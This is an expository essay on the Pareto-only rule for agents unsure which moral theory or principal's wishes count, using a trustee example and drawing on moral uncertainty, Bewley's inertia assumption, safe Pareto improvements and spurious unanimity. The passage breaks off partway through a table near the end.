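# The Pareto-only rule for agents uncertain whose objective counts

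## Acting without knowing which objective is the right one

An agent can know exactly what every option would bring about and still not know which standard to judge the results by. Decision theory mostly deals with a different problem, uncertainty about facts. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of someone deciding whether to pack waterproofs without knowing if it will rain. The standard advice is to weigh each outcome by its probability and take the option that does best on average. The traveller has no doubt about her aims, since she dislikes both getting wet and carrying bulky gear. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) points out that standard frameworks generally take values as fixed in this way.

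The Pareto-only rule is a cautious policy for an agent that does not know which objective is the right one. The agent keeps to a starting point, usually the present arrangement, unless a change would be better by at least one of the possible objectives and worse by none. Economists have long applied the same test to groups of people, and it is named after one of them, Vilfredo Pareto.

### Three kinds of doubt

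Philosophers have written most about doubt between moral theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know that the tax would leave people now living worse off and future people better off, but they don't know how to weigh one group against the other, so they don't know what to do. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She puts 40% of her confidence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, which permits only the pie; 30% in one that includes pigs but treats clams as negligible, which permits only the linguine; 10% in one that includes all animals, which permits only the curry; and 20% in a view that forbids eating pork but permits either of the other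 dishes. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, discuss the problem in machine learning. A machine could be trained by rewarding whatever a particular moral theory makes correct, but people disagree widely about morality.

An agent may instead be acting for one principal, a person or body whose wishes it is supposed to carry out, without knowing those wishes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats this as a game between a human and a machine assistant. The machine aims to maximize the human's utility and has to infer her tastes from her messages. She takes part because she expects it to recommend acts that improve on the status quo and that she cannot identify by herself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also starts its account of a good assistant with one that does not presume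 certainty about a person's preferences.

An agent can remain unsure which objective is right even with a complete record of the principal's choices, because people choose inconsistently. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel propose, roughly, ranking x above y when the person never chooses y with x available. If she sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, the two options stay unranked.

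An agent may also know what each of several people wants but not which of them it should serve. The law has a procedure for a version of this problem, called interpleader. *Catch Rule 22* (2020), a law-review comment, describes a holder of money or property who admits that it belongs to someone else but is unsure which claimant should have it. The holder hands the asset over and leaves the claimants to contest it. The US federal statute (reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC 1335*) covers property worth $500 or more with at least two adverse claimants from different states or countries.

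These cases have a common structure, but a loss means something different in each. MacAskill and colleagues remark that one can be unfair to a person and cannot be unfair to a theory. If Kira orders the curry, which comes last on the human-centred theory, nobody has a complaint to make on that theory's behalf. A theory has no interests, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accordingly call talk of theories "bargaining" a metaphor. (A mistaken moral choice can of course hurt people. What makes their hurt matter is then the true theory, and the false ones have lost nothing.)

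As with theories, neglecting a wrong guess about what a single principal wants harms no one. *Geometric UDT*, an essay on machines that learn human values, describes a case in which humanity wants either puppies or rainbows and nobody yet knows which. If humanity wants puppies, no one is worse off for a shortage of rainbows.

When two people claim a fund and only one has a right to it, the other is still a person with plans who can be disappointed. It is less clear whether he is also wronged. A man with no right to the money has no complaint merely because he did not receive it, though he might have one against an agent who risked violating a right the man could well have had. The possibility that someone could fairly object is therefore a reason for caution that applies directly to people, but applying it to theories requires a good deal of extra argument.

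In all of these cases, being 60% sure that a person's wishes are the ones that count is different from being sure that they count for 60%. Part of the discussion beneath *Geometric UDT* depends on this distinction. "Half rainbows, half puppies" might describe someone with mixed tastes, who gets a good part of what she wants from a world full of rainbows. It might also describe someone who is equally likely to care only about rainbows or only about puppies, in which case the same world has a 50% chance of giving her nothing she values.

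### Objectives, credences and Pareto improvements

The same terms apply to all three kinds of doubt. A *candidate objective* is a moral theory, a preference ordering or a person's set of aims that the agent thinks may be the one that counts. The agent's *credence* in a candidate objective is its degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that it is the one that counts. Each candidate objective ranks the options and often scores them too. The score a moral theory gives an option is usually called the option's *choiceworthiness*, and it measures how strongly the theory favours that option.

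Write uᵢ(x) for the score of option x on candidate objective i. Then x is a *Pareto improvement* on y when

uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every i, and uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for at least one i.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a diner who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case the dishes are equally good, but she gives some credence to the view that it does, in which case the risotto is better. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so it is a Pareto improvement on the foie gras.

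*Accounting for Context* (2026) uses a weaker principle, weak Pareto, which requires a method of choice to rank b above a only when b scores strictly higher on *every* theory. This principle doesn't apply to the diner, because one of her two views rates her options equally.

An option is *Pareto-efficient* when no available option is a Pareto improvement on it, and all such options together form the Pareto frontier. An option that comes strictly first on even one candidate objective is efficient, because every alternative is worse by that objective and so cannot be a Pareto improvement. Each of Kira's three dishes comes strictly first on one of her utilitarian theories, so all three are Pareto-efficient and the Pareto test does not help her choose among them.

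### The trustee

Suppose a trustee manages a fund under a badly drafted deed. She is 60% sure that it binds her to follow Ann's wishes and 40% sure that it binds her to follow Ben's. She knows exactly what both of them want, but no court will settle the matter before she has to act. She has four options.

| Option | Score by Ann's wishes (credence 0.6) | Score by Ben's wishes (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
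| S, the present arrangement | 2 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 10 |

S is the *baseline*, the option against which the trustee judges any proposed change. Moving from S to A raises both scores, so A is a Pareto improvement on S. This is the only Pareto improvement among the four options. Moving from S to C raises Ann's score from 2 to 10 but lowers Ben's from 2 to 1, and moving from S to D does the reverse. Any move between A, C and D also raises one score and lowers the other. A, C and D are therefore Pareto-efficient, and S is not.

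These comparisons did not depend on the trustee's credences. They would all have had the same results even if the trustee had been 99% sure that Ann's wishes bind her.

### Why the two columns cannot simply be added

Adding across the rows gives 11 each for C and D, 6 for A and 4 for S, but these totals depend on a choice that nobody has yet justified.

The standard way to assign numbers to preferences, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses choices between lotteries, in which each outcome has a stated probability. Ann's scores of 2 for S, 3 for A and 10 for C record that she is indifferent between having A for certain and a lottery with a 1/8 chance of C and a 7/8 chance of S, because 1/8 × 10 + 7/8 × 2 = 3. Scores of 0, 1 and 8 would record the same fact, and so would 20, 30 and 100. If u represents her preferences, so does ku + c for any constant c and any positive k, because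 the ratios between intervals stay the same. *Utility function* illustrates this with an agent for whom the step from vanilla to chocolate ice cream is 60% of the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 5 to each, changes neither the 60% figure nor the agent's choices.

Such a scale has no natural zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain that ratios of distances from zero are meaningful only under a further assumption, for instance that some option has a privileged utility of zero. Without such an assumption, the 10 and the 2 in Ann's column do not show that C is five times as good for her as S.

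An objective's scale also has no natural unit, so the totals depend on an arbitrary choice. Doubling Ben's scores leaves his preferences the same, but C then totals 12 and D totals 21, so they no longer tie. Adding a constant to his scores would not have affected the comparison, because it raises every total equally. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, make the general point that transforming one theory's scores and leaving the others alone will usually change the overall ranking. To add the columns, the trustee needs an *exchange rate*, the number of units on one objective's scale that equal one unit on the other's.

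Finding an exchange rate between two theories is hard even when they are closely related. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, on which a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. Both imply that saving two similar lives is twice as good as saving one. A natural method is therefore to treat the value of saving the second life as equal on the two theories, but this gives different exchange rates for patients of different ages. Suppose the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length, and a drug would give each of two sixteen-year-olds nine more years. Saving the second patient adds 25 − 16 = 9 utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit, so the rate is nine to one. If both patients are sixty-four, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so the rate is between sixteen and seventeen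 to one. (The book rounds the prioritarian gain to 0.5 and gets eighteen.)

Economists argued about whether people's utilities can be compared long before philosophers asked the same about moral theories. Kenneth Arrow held that comparing one person's utility with another's has no meaning. Amartya Sen replied that a planner judging which social arrangement is better may be justified in using comparable measurements of welfare, and may even need them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts. If Sen is right, the trustee could in principle learn something about Ann's and Ben's lives that would fix a rate for trading one's welfare against the other's. It is much less obvious what anyone could learn about two moral theories that would fix a rate between them.

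Pareto comparisons don't require a rate for converting between Ann's scores and Ben's, because they compare each person's scores only with that same person's other scores. Multiplying either person's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, therefore doesn't change any of the results.

### Adding a lottery

The trustee could also toss a fair coin to choose between C and D. The expected score by Ann's wishes is then ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, and by Ben's it is also 5.5. Because the scores come from preferences over lotteries, these averages correctly measure how Ann and Ben each rank the coin toss beforehand. The coin toss is a Pareto improvement on both A and S, so once it is an option, A is no longer Pareto-efficient.

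The coin need not be fair. If C has probability p, the expected scores are 1 + 9p for Ann and 10 − 9p for Ben, and the lottery is a Pareto improvement on A for any p from 2/9 to 7/9. At p = 2/9, the scores are (3, 8), so Ann's score is the same as under A and Ben's is much higher. If every value of p is available, the Pareto frontier is the straight line from C to D.

All of this holds only before the toss. Afterwards the trustee carries out C or D, and one of the two people scores 1 instead of the 2 they would have scored under the present arrangement.

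Other methods use the trustee's credences. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) weights each score by credence, at some exchange rate between the scales, and chooses the option with the highest sum. A moral parliament gives each candidate objective delegates in proportion to credence, who then negotiate and vote. Either method can lead the trustee to C, which gives Ann eight times the gain over S that A does but lowers Ben's score by one point on his own scale. The Pareto-only rule forbids any change that is a loss by either Ann's or Ben's wishes, so it rules out C.

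## What the Pareto-only rule says, and what it does not say

As a procedure, the Pareto-only rule has five steps.

1. Fix a baseline b.
2. List the candidate objectives.
3. Score every available option by each candidate objective.
4. Keep an option only if no candidate objective ranks it below b and at least one ranks it above b.
5. If no option remains, stay at b. If any remain, the agent may move to one of them.

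The options that pass step 4 are the Pareto improvements on b. Write P(b) for the set of them.

When the trustee has only her four original options and starts from S, P(S) contains just A. If she had started from C, with the same deed and the same evidence, P(C) would have been empty and she would have had to stay at C. The result therefore depends a good deal on which option is the baseline.

### Settling the details

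Step 4 allows an option even when some objectives are indifferent to it. A stricter version would require a gain by every objective, so a single indifferent objective could block an option. If the diner's default were foie gras, the stricter version would stop her from switching to the risotto, because one of her two views is indifferent between them. Likewise, a moral theory concerned only with promises would block any tax reform that broke none. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) describes a voting rule similar to Step 4 for choices between two alternatives. Under that rule, the status quo remains if anyone strictly prefers it, so an indifferent voter cannot block a change.

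The agent may also be unsure of the facts. Suppose a fifth option, E, scores 3 by Ben's wishes whatever happens, but by Ann's wishes it scores 4 if the property market rises and 1 if it falls. If the trustee thinks a rise is 60% likely, E's expected score by Ann's wishes is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, which is higher than her score of 2 under S. A rule that compares expected scores therefore permits E. If the rule instead forbade any chance of a loss, it would rule out E and almost everything else, since nearly any act might turn out worse than doing nothing.

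Whether the trustee may toss a coin between C and D depends on the same distinction. The toss is a Pareto improvement on S beforehand (*ex ante*) but not afterwards (*ex post*). The ex ante version still allows no expected loss by either Ann's wishes or Ben's. It averages only over chance and uncertainty about facts, not over uncertainty about whose wishes count. The ex post version seems better suited to candidate objectives that belong to people, since the loser of the toss has to live with the result, though the loser has a weaker complaint if they would have accepted the gamble beforehand.

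The agent uses its credences only at step 2, when it decides what to list. Read literally, the rule lists everything with a credence above zero, so a theory with a credence of one in a million can block a change as effectively as one with a credence of 60%. A cut-off at, say, 1% would exclude very unlikely theories, but it would also make the result depend on how finely the agent divides its theories. A theory with a credence of 1.5% could block a change, but if the agent split it into two versions with 0.75% each, neither could. Without a cut-off, the rule doesn't have this problem. Listing an objective twice makes no difference, and neither does adding the average of two objectives already on the list, because an option that is no worse by either objective is also no worse by their average.

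Another way to soften the rule is to tolerate small losses. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) gives an example of a consumer who will not give up more than a fixed amount of each good she holds. If those amounts are zero, she refuses any loss, and as they grow without limit, she becomes an ordinary maximizer. If the trustee tolerated a loss of one point on each scale, both C and D would become permissible. She could still apply the rule without an exchange rate, but it is hard to see how she could justify a one-point tolerance for both Ann and Ben without comparing what a point means to each.

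### Permission without selection

Pareto efficiency is a different requirement. It forbids an option only if another available option is better by one person's wishes and no worse by anyone else's, and it ignores the baseline. C is efficient, so a trustee who cared only about efficiency could choose it and lower Ben's score. The Pareto-only rule forbids C but permits A, even when the fair coin is available and would be better than A by both Ann's wishes and Ben's.

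In *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, Bossert and Suzumura (2007) require a "non-deteriorating" choice only to be at least as good as a reference option, for every agent if there are several. Game theorists call this individual rationality. An agent that never moves from the reference option satisfies it. Bossert and Suzumura treat efficiency as a separate condition that can be added.

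The two conditions together still leave the trustee a wide choice. In a lottery between C and D, neither expected score falls below 2 as long as the probability of C is between 1/9 and 8/9. So from S the rule permits every point on the frontier from (2, 9), where Ben gets the whole gain, to (9, 2), where Ann does. If the trustee can also include S and A in her lotteries, the rule permits every point in the triangle with corners S, (2, 9) and (9, 2), except S itself, which is the baseline.

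The trustee needs more than the Pareto-only rule to choose a single point. In the version of Masatlioglu and Ok's model with several criteria, the agent discards every option that is worse than her present holding by any criterion, then takes the option with the highest sum. On the scores as given, every point on the trustee's line ties with a sum of 11. If she doubles Ben's scores, (2, 9) wins. If she instead leaves the scales alone and weights the scores by her credences of 0.6 and 0.4, (9, 2) wins, with 6.2 against 4.8 for (2, 9). The Pareto-only rule permits this choice because Ben's expected score is still exactly 2, even though eight times out of nine he ends up with a score of 1. Bargaining theory offers other ways of choosing among the permitted points.

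### Maximin

The Pareto-only rule is easy to confuse with maximin, which chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. Both rules pick A from the trustee's four original options, whose lowest scores are 2 for S, 3 for A, and 1 for each of C and D. But we can add 10 to all of Ben's scores without changing his preferences.

| Option | Ann | Ben, with 10 added | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 12 | 2 |
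| A | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 20 | 1 |

Maximin now picks C, which is Ben's least preferred option. It has to compare Ann's level with Ben's, a comparison the Pareto-only rule never makes. Maximin also has no baseline, so it gives the same answer whether the trustee starts from S or from D. It never ranks a Pareto improvement below the starting point, since a change that lowers no score cannot lower the lowest one, but it recommends many changes that are not Pareto improvements.

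### Safe Pareto improvements

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been by default, whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, credits the idea to a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. In that paper, each party leaves the bargaining to a delegate and may change the delegate's instructions. The change is a function f that turns the parties' combined strategies s into new strategies f(s). It is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every s under consideration, the results of f(s) are at least as good for every party as the results of s.

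In the Center's example, two agents negotiate over which values to build into a successor. One demands a 50% share whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both could adopt "renegotiation", which keeps their demands but adds a clause saying that if the talks fail and the other side has the same clause, each tries to take over without using the device. A fight for control is a bad outcome, but both prefer it to destruction, and neither has to lower its demand or agree on a fair share.

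In work on safe Pareto improvements, the parties know their own objectives but are unsure what strategies they and their delegates will end up using. "Safe" means that the improvement doesn't depend on which strategies those are. A safe Pareto improvement involves comparing one whole way of bargaining with another, whereas under the Pareto-only rule an option is judged against a baseline.

Unlike moral theories, the parties can change their demands in response to each other, so an improvement for everyone may still fail to attract everyone. As the Center notes, one side may fear that if it agrees to soften the consequences of failure, the other will demand more. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, prove that under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use renegotiation. Renegotiation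 then guarantees each player the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, but no more. The parties may also hold out for different safe improvements, a selection problem much like the trustee's.

### Bewley's inertia assumption

The closest formal relative of the Pareto-only rule comes from the study of uncertainty about facts. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk, where one knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where one doesn't. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, made the distinction precise by dropping an assumption called completeness, according to which an agent can compare any two options and either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A Bewley agent has one utility function u and a whole set M of probability distributions. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2024), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*,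 state the condition for preferring x to y as

E_μ[u(x)] > E_μ[u(y)] for every μ in M,

where E_μ is the expected value under the distribution μ. Theorists call this a unanimity representation, because the agent has a preference only where all the distributions agree.

Suppose an investor holds an asset worth 2 to her in either of two states of the economy, and she puts the probability of the first state anywhere from 30% to 60%. An asset worth 5 in the first state and 1 in the second has an expected value between 2.2 and 3.4, so she prefers it, even though it is worth less in the second state. An asset worth 5 in the first state and nothing in the second has an expected value between 1.5 and 3, so she lacks a preference between it and the asset she holds.

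She isn't indifferent either. An indifferent investor would switch for a small bonus, but adding 0.1 to the second asset's value in each state only changes the range to between 1.6 and 3.1, and she still cannot rank the two assets. An incomplete preference therefore does not determine her choice, so Bewley added the *inertia assumption*: there is a status quo, and the agent accepts an alternative only if she prefers it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) compares this to criminal law, where the evidence often proves neither guilt nor innocence and the verdict is then not guilty by default.

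Inertia is a separate assumption that needs its own defence. The central problem of the published version of Bewley's paper, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is how to make inertia precise and defend its rationality. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that without inertia an agent with incomplete preferences could make a series of mutually inconsistent decisions. The Bank's paper also describes some consequences that apply to the trustee. A mixture of two alternatives may be acceptable when neither is acceptable alone, as with the coin toss between C and D. Narrowing the range of probabilities makes the agent more willing to leave the status quo. If the investor narrowed hers to between 45% and 55%, the asset worth 5 or nothing would have an expected value of at least 2.25, and she would take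 it. And when several alternatives beat the status quo, inertia doesn't determine which to choose.

The Pareto-only rule can be derived from Bewley's theory by replacing each probability distribution with a candidate objective and each expected value with that objective's score. Bewley's distributions all share one utility function, so gains and losses under different distributions are in the same units, but Ann's and Ben's scores have no common unit. Unanimity still applies because it never relied on a common unit, whereas averaging and maximin require a way to convert one score into the other.

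We can also make the connection by treating "Ann's wishes bind me" and "Ben's wishes bind me" as two states of the world. Suppose a Bewley trustee's credence in the first ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, and she trades the two scales one for one. When her credence in Ann is w, the expected score of C is 1 + 9w, which is at least 5.5 across her range. S always scores 2, so she moves to C. She would stay with S only if her range reached down to 1/9 or below. If the range runs from 0 to 1, an option must not lose in either state, which is the Pareto-only rule apart from the treatment of ties. Gilboa and colleagues make the general point that when the set of credences includes every probability distribution, unanimity becomes dominance in every state. A trustee who follows the Pareto-only rule therefore acts as if she had no idea which objective counts, even though in this example she is 60% sure.

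Gilboa and colleagues doubt that it is always natural to treat uncertainty about what one wants as uncertainty about facts. It works for someone who cannot choose between hiring a small car and a comfortable one, since she may be unsure mainly about her travel plans. It works less well for a diner choosing between steak and lobster at a restaurant she knows well.

### Later models of status quo bias and caution

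Bewley began with incomplete preferences and assumed inertia. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, starts from the assumption that making an option the status quo strengthens its appeal. Adding standard conditions on choice, he proves that such an agent leaves the status quo only for an option that is no worse under any distribution in a set and better under at least one. The agent can also choose among the options that pass this test. In one version, she does so using a single distribution from inside the set, as the trustee does when she weights the permitted points by her credences.

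People favour what they already have. Masatlioglu and Ok cite a 1989 experiment by Knetsch in which almost half the participants offered a choice of two goods chose the first, but around 90% of those given it at the start kept it. The usual explanation is that losses weigh more heavily than gains. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) offers another explanation, that people are unsure how to trade one good against another. Someone who thinks a mug may be worth $1 or $2 and always uses the more pessimistic figure will pay at most $1 for it and sell it for no less than $2. At $1.50 she neither buys nor sells. The Pareto-only rule gives the same result, because at that price each trade is a loss on one of her two valuations. But the agent in the paper has complete preferences, since she converts everything into money and ranks options by their worst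 valuation.

Researchers have found that the reluctance to trade is weaker for familiar goods and does not correlate with dislike of losses in gambles. Both findings support the view that uncertainty about trade-offs is a cause of the reluctance. They don't settle whether an agent in doubt ought to choose the way people do.

Gilboa and colleagues show how an agent with two rankings can get from unanimity to maximin. The first ranking covers only the comparisons she could convince any reasonable person of, and it works by unanimity over a set of probability distributions. The second has to be complete, because she must decide. Under an axiom they call Caution, she takes a sure thing over an uncertain option unless the first ranking puts the uncertain option at least as high. Together with their other axioms, this makes the second ranking maximin over the same set of distributions. They admit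 that Caution is extreme. If she considers every distribution possible, she ranks a certain zero above an option that pays 1 in every state but one and loses a tiny amount in that one.

Some models depart from unanimity itself. In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences*, Echenique and colleagues study an agent who switches only if the new option's worst expected value exceeds the status quo's best. Suppose the status quo is worth 1 in one state and 3 in another, and the agent puts the first state's probability between 50% and 80%. The status quo's expected value then lies between 1.4 and 2. An alternative worth 0.3 more in each state has an expected value between 1.7 and 2.3. Because 1.7 is below 2, the agent turns the alternative down, even though it is better in both states. The model describes people who know roughly what range of results each option can bring but cannot compare the two state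 by state, so an agent that can make that comparison does not have this reason to refuse.

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) includes a more permissive model, in which the agent sorts the distributions into several sets and needs unanimity within only one of them. If the trustee sorted objectives this way and gave Ann's wishes and Ben's wishes separate sets, the trustee could move from S to C because Ann's score rises, then back to S because Ben's score rises.

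## Arguments for the rule and the choice of baseline

When the trustee refuses to move from S to C, she gives up an eight-point gain by Ann's wishes to avoid a one-point loss by Ben's, even though she thinks Ann's wishes are more likely to bind her. The main argument for refusing has three premises.

1. Exactly one of the candidate objectives is correct.
2. Whichever it is, a Pareto improvement is no worse by it than the baseline.
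3. The agent should not risk making things worse by the correct objective.
4. So the agent should leave the baseline only for a Pareto improvement.

The first two premises show that Pareto improvements are safe. If the trustee moves from S to A, she gains a point no matter whose wishes bind her. These premises give her a reason to permit A but not to forbid C, so the word "only" in the conclusion depends entirely on the third premise.

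The safety of a Pareto improvement also depends on having a complete list of the people whose wishes might count. If the deed actually binds the trustee to follow a third person, Carol, then A could be a loss by her wishes, which are the only ones that count. Adding Carol to the list would restore the guarantee, but it would also give the trustee one more possible reason to refuse any change.

### Losses and forgone gains

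If Ben's wishes bind the trustee, moving to C loses one point. If Ann's do, staying at S forgoes eight. The third premise forbids risking the first mistake but allows risking the second. A premise that treated them alike would forbid any option that might score lower than some alternative by the correct objective. But only C ranks first by Ann's wishes and only D by Ben's, so that premise would forbid every option. A defender of the rule therefore has to hold that causing a loss by acting is worse than forgoing an equal gain.

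To justify the rule, a loss would have to matter far more than a gain of the same size. Suppose the trustee trades the two scales one for one. Moving to C then offers an expected gain of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she should refuse only if a point lost matters more than twelve times as much as a point gained. The rule would forbid C however high it scored by Ann's wishes, so no finite multiple is large enough to justify it.

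Many people think that harming someone is worse than failing to help them, which could justify some asymmetry. This argument fits the case of Ann and Ben better than the case of two moral theories, because a theory that accepts the distinction already gives harmful acts a lower score, and building the distinction into the rule counts it twice. Utilitarianism rejects the distinction, so the rule would impose it on that theory.

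The premise may also seem more plausible than it is. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews evidence that people give more weight to outcomes described as losses, and that they prefer a harm caused by inaction to a smaller harm caused by action. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% chose a programme that would certainly save 200 over one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the experimenters described the first programme as one under which 400 would die, only 22% chose it. Changing the reference point reversed the majority's choice although the outcomes were identical. Intuitions that change this easily only weakly support a rule whose results depend heavily on a reference point.

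The ex ante version of the rule faces a further difficulty. It permits option E, which has a 40% chance of lowering the score by Ann's wishes because the property market may fall. Its defenders must explain why the trustee may accept a 40% chance of a loss when her doubt is about the market, but not when it is about the deed. The best available explanation is that a gain and a loss by Ann's wishes lie on the same scale, so the trustee can weigh them against each other, whereas a gain by Ann's wishes and a loss by Ben's do not.

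### Doing without exchange rates and exact credences

Economists adopted the Pareto comparison for much the same reason. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) recounts how Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists in the 1930s that comparisons between people's utilities had no scientific basis. The "new welfare economics" of the 1940s kept the Pareto comparison as its one basic test of social improvement.

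Without an exchange rate, the trustee cannot say that either C or S is better overall. The two are unranked, so staying at S follows only if she adds something like Bewley's inertia assumption.

The Pareto-only rule is not the only rule that avoids exchange rates. An agent could instead follow whichever objective it has most credence in, in which case the trustee would choose C. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that such an agent would choose an option that is slightly better on a theory with 51% credence, even if a theory with the other 49% ranks it as enormously worse. That is a good reason to reject the procedure, but it has nothing to do with exchange rates.

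The agent may also know something about the rate without knowing it exactly. Let w be the trustee's credence that Ann's wishes bind her, and let one of Ben's points equal r of Ann's. Moving from S to C then raises the expected score when

8w > (1 − w)r.

At a credence of 0.6, this holds for any r below 12. If she knows only that w is at least 0.5, it holds for any r below 8. So she has a reason to move, even without exact values for w and r, if she is sure that Ann's wishes are at least as likely to bind her as Ben's and that one of Ben's points is worth less than eight of Ann's. Sen lists partial comparability of this kind among the ideas that have concerned him most.

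As with the Bewley trustee's credences, ignorance of r leads to the Pareto-only rule only if r could take any positive value. An agent may have no bounds on r when comparing two moral theories, but this is harder to believe when a trustee is comparing two people whose lives the trustee knows well. An agent that can decide which objectives are too unlikely to list already has rough credences, and a rule that doesn't need exact credences could still use rough ones.

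### Agreement for opposite reasons

Unanimous agreement may be weak evidence that a change is good. Suppose a sixth option, F, stakes the fund on the property market. If the market rises, F scores 4 by Ann's wishes and 0 by Ben's. If it falls, the scores are reversed. Ann is 90% sure the market will rise, and Ben is 90% sure it will fall. Each therefore expects a score of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from F, and both tell the trustee they prefer it to S, which gives them 2 each.

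Ann and Ben cannot both be right. If the probability of a rise is q, their expected scores are 4q and 4 − 4q. These add up to 4, so they can't both be above 2. Ann and Ben share a preference because they want opposite results and have opposite beliefs, and the two disagreements cancel out. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an observer no reason to adopt the shared preference.

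*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each scores winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he is more than 5/6 sure of winning. Each is at least 85% sure he will win. But for any probabilities they might share, their expected scores add up to −4, so at least one would do better not to fight.

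Gilboa and colleagues respond by limiting which agreements count. They call an act a lottery if everyone agrees on the probabilities of its outcomes. The *restricted Pareto condition* requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It does not apply to the duel or to F, because the parties disagree about the odds. In a model where society and all its members maximize expected utility, they prove that the condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and society's probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. Mongin had earlier proved that a Pareto condition covering all acts leads to dictatorship or contradiction when beliefs and tastes differ.

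Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) later proposed a different test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They observe that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken, and they accept a unanimous preference if a single belief would justify it for everyone, even if nobody holds that belief. F fails this test too, since no value of q puts both expected scores above 2.

Agreement about probabilities is not always enough either. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own, and put it back. An observer then asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Anyone who has drawn a white ball will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew white as well. If both answer 10%, any average of their answers is also 10%, but the observer can work out that both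 drew white, so the number is certainly even.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the restricted Pareto condition, which can commit society to a preference that everyone would give up after pooling their private information. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) adds that one theorem should not settle both what to believe, which is a question about evidence, and how to weigh people's utilities, which is a question of ethics. The result is also fragile, since *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* proves that the impossibility returns for a wide variety of models in which some people have a range of probabilities, as Bewley's investor does.

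The trustee can avoid most of this trouble by asking Ann and Ben how much they value each outcome and what they know about the market, and then using her own probabilities for both columns. If she does this, F can never pass the test. The danger is greater for an agent that only collects verdicts, for instance by polling people or consulting moral traditions that have factual beliefs built in.

### Agreement between theories when the facts are certain

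Mongin argues that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is in doubt about the facts. In his example, everyone is certain that a bridge to a richer country will end a poor country's traditional way of life and make its poor more comfortable. One group, the cynics, welcomes the end of the old ways but regrets the comfort, which may encourage the poor to make political demands. The sentimentalists have the opposite view. If each group scores the effect it likes at 3 and the effect it dislikes at −1, both score the bridge at 2. Mongin thinks an observer should still not endorse the bridge just because the groups agree on it, since their reasons conflict and the Pareto principle offers no way to decide between them.

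An agent that is unsure which objective is correct can answer Mongin. If either the cynics or the sentimentalists are right, the bridge is an improvement, and the agent can know this without knowing why. But it is hard to be sure that one group is right about everything. An agent that takes seriously both the sentimentalists' view of the old ways and the cynics' view of the comfort should give some credence to a theory that accepts both complaints, which scores the bridge at −1 − 1 = −2. Once the agent considers that theory, the bridge is no longer a Pareto improvement. Spurious unanimity between theories is therefore often a sign that the agent has failed to consider a plausible combination of them.

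*Accounting for Context* goes further and defends a method that sometimes overrides agreement between all the theories. In its example, a firefighting robot in a hospital, in a country under blockade, can save only one of two rooms. The left room holds scarce insulin and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Both of the robot's theories favour saving the left room.

| Theory | Initial credence | Left | Right |
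|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
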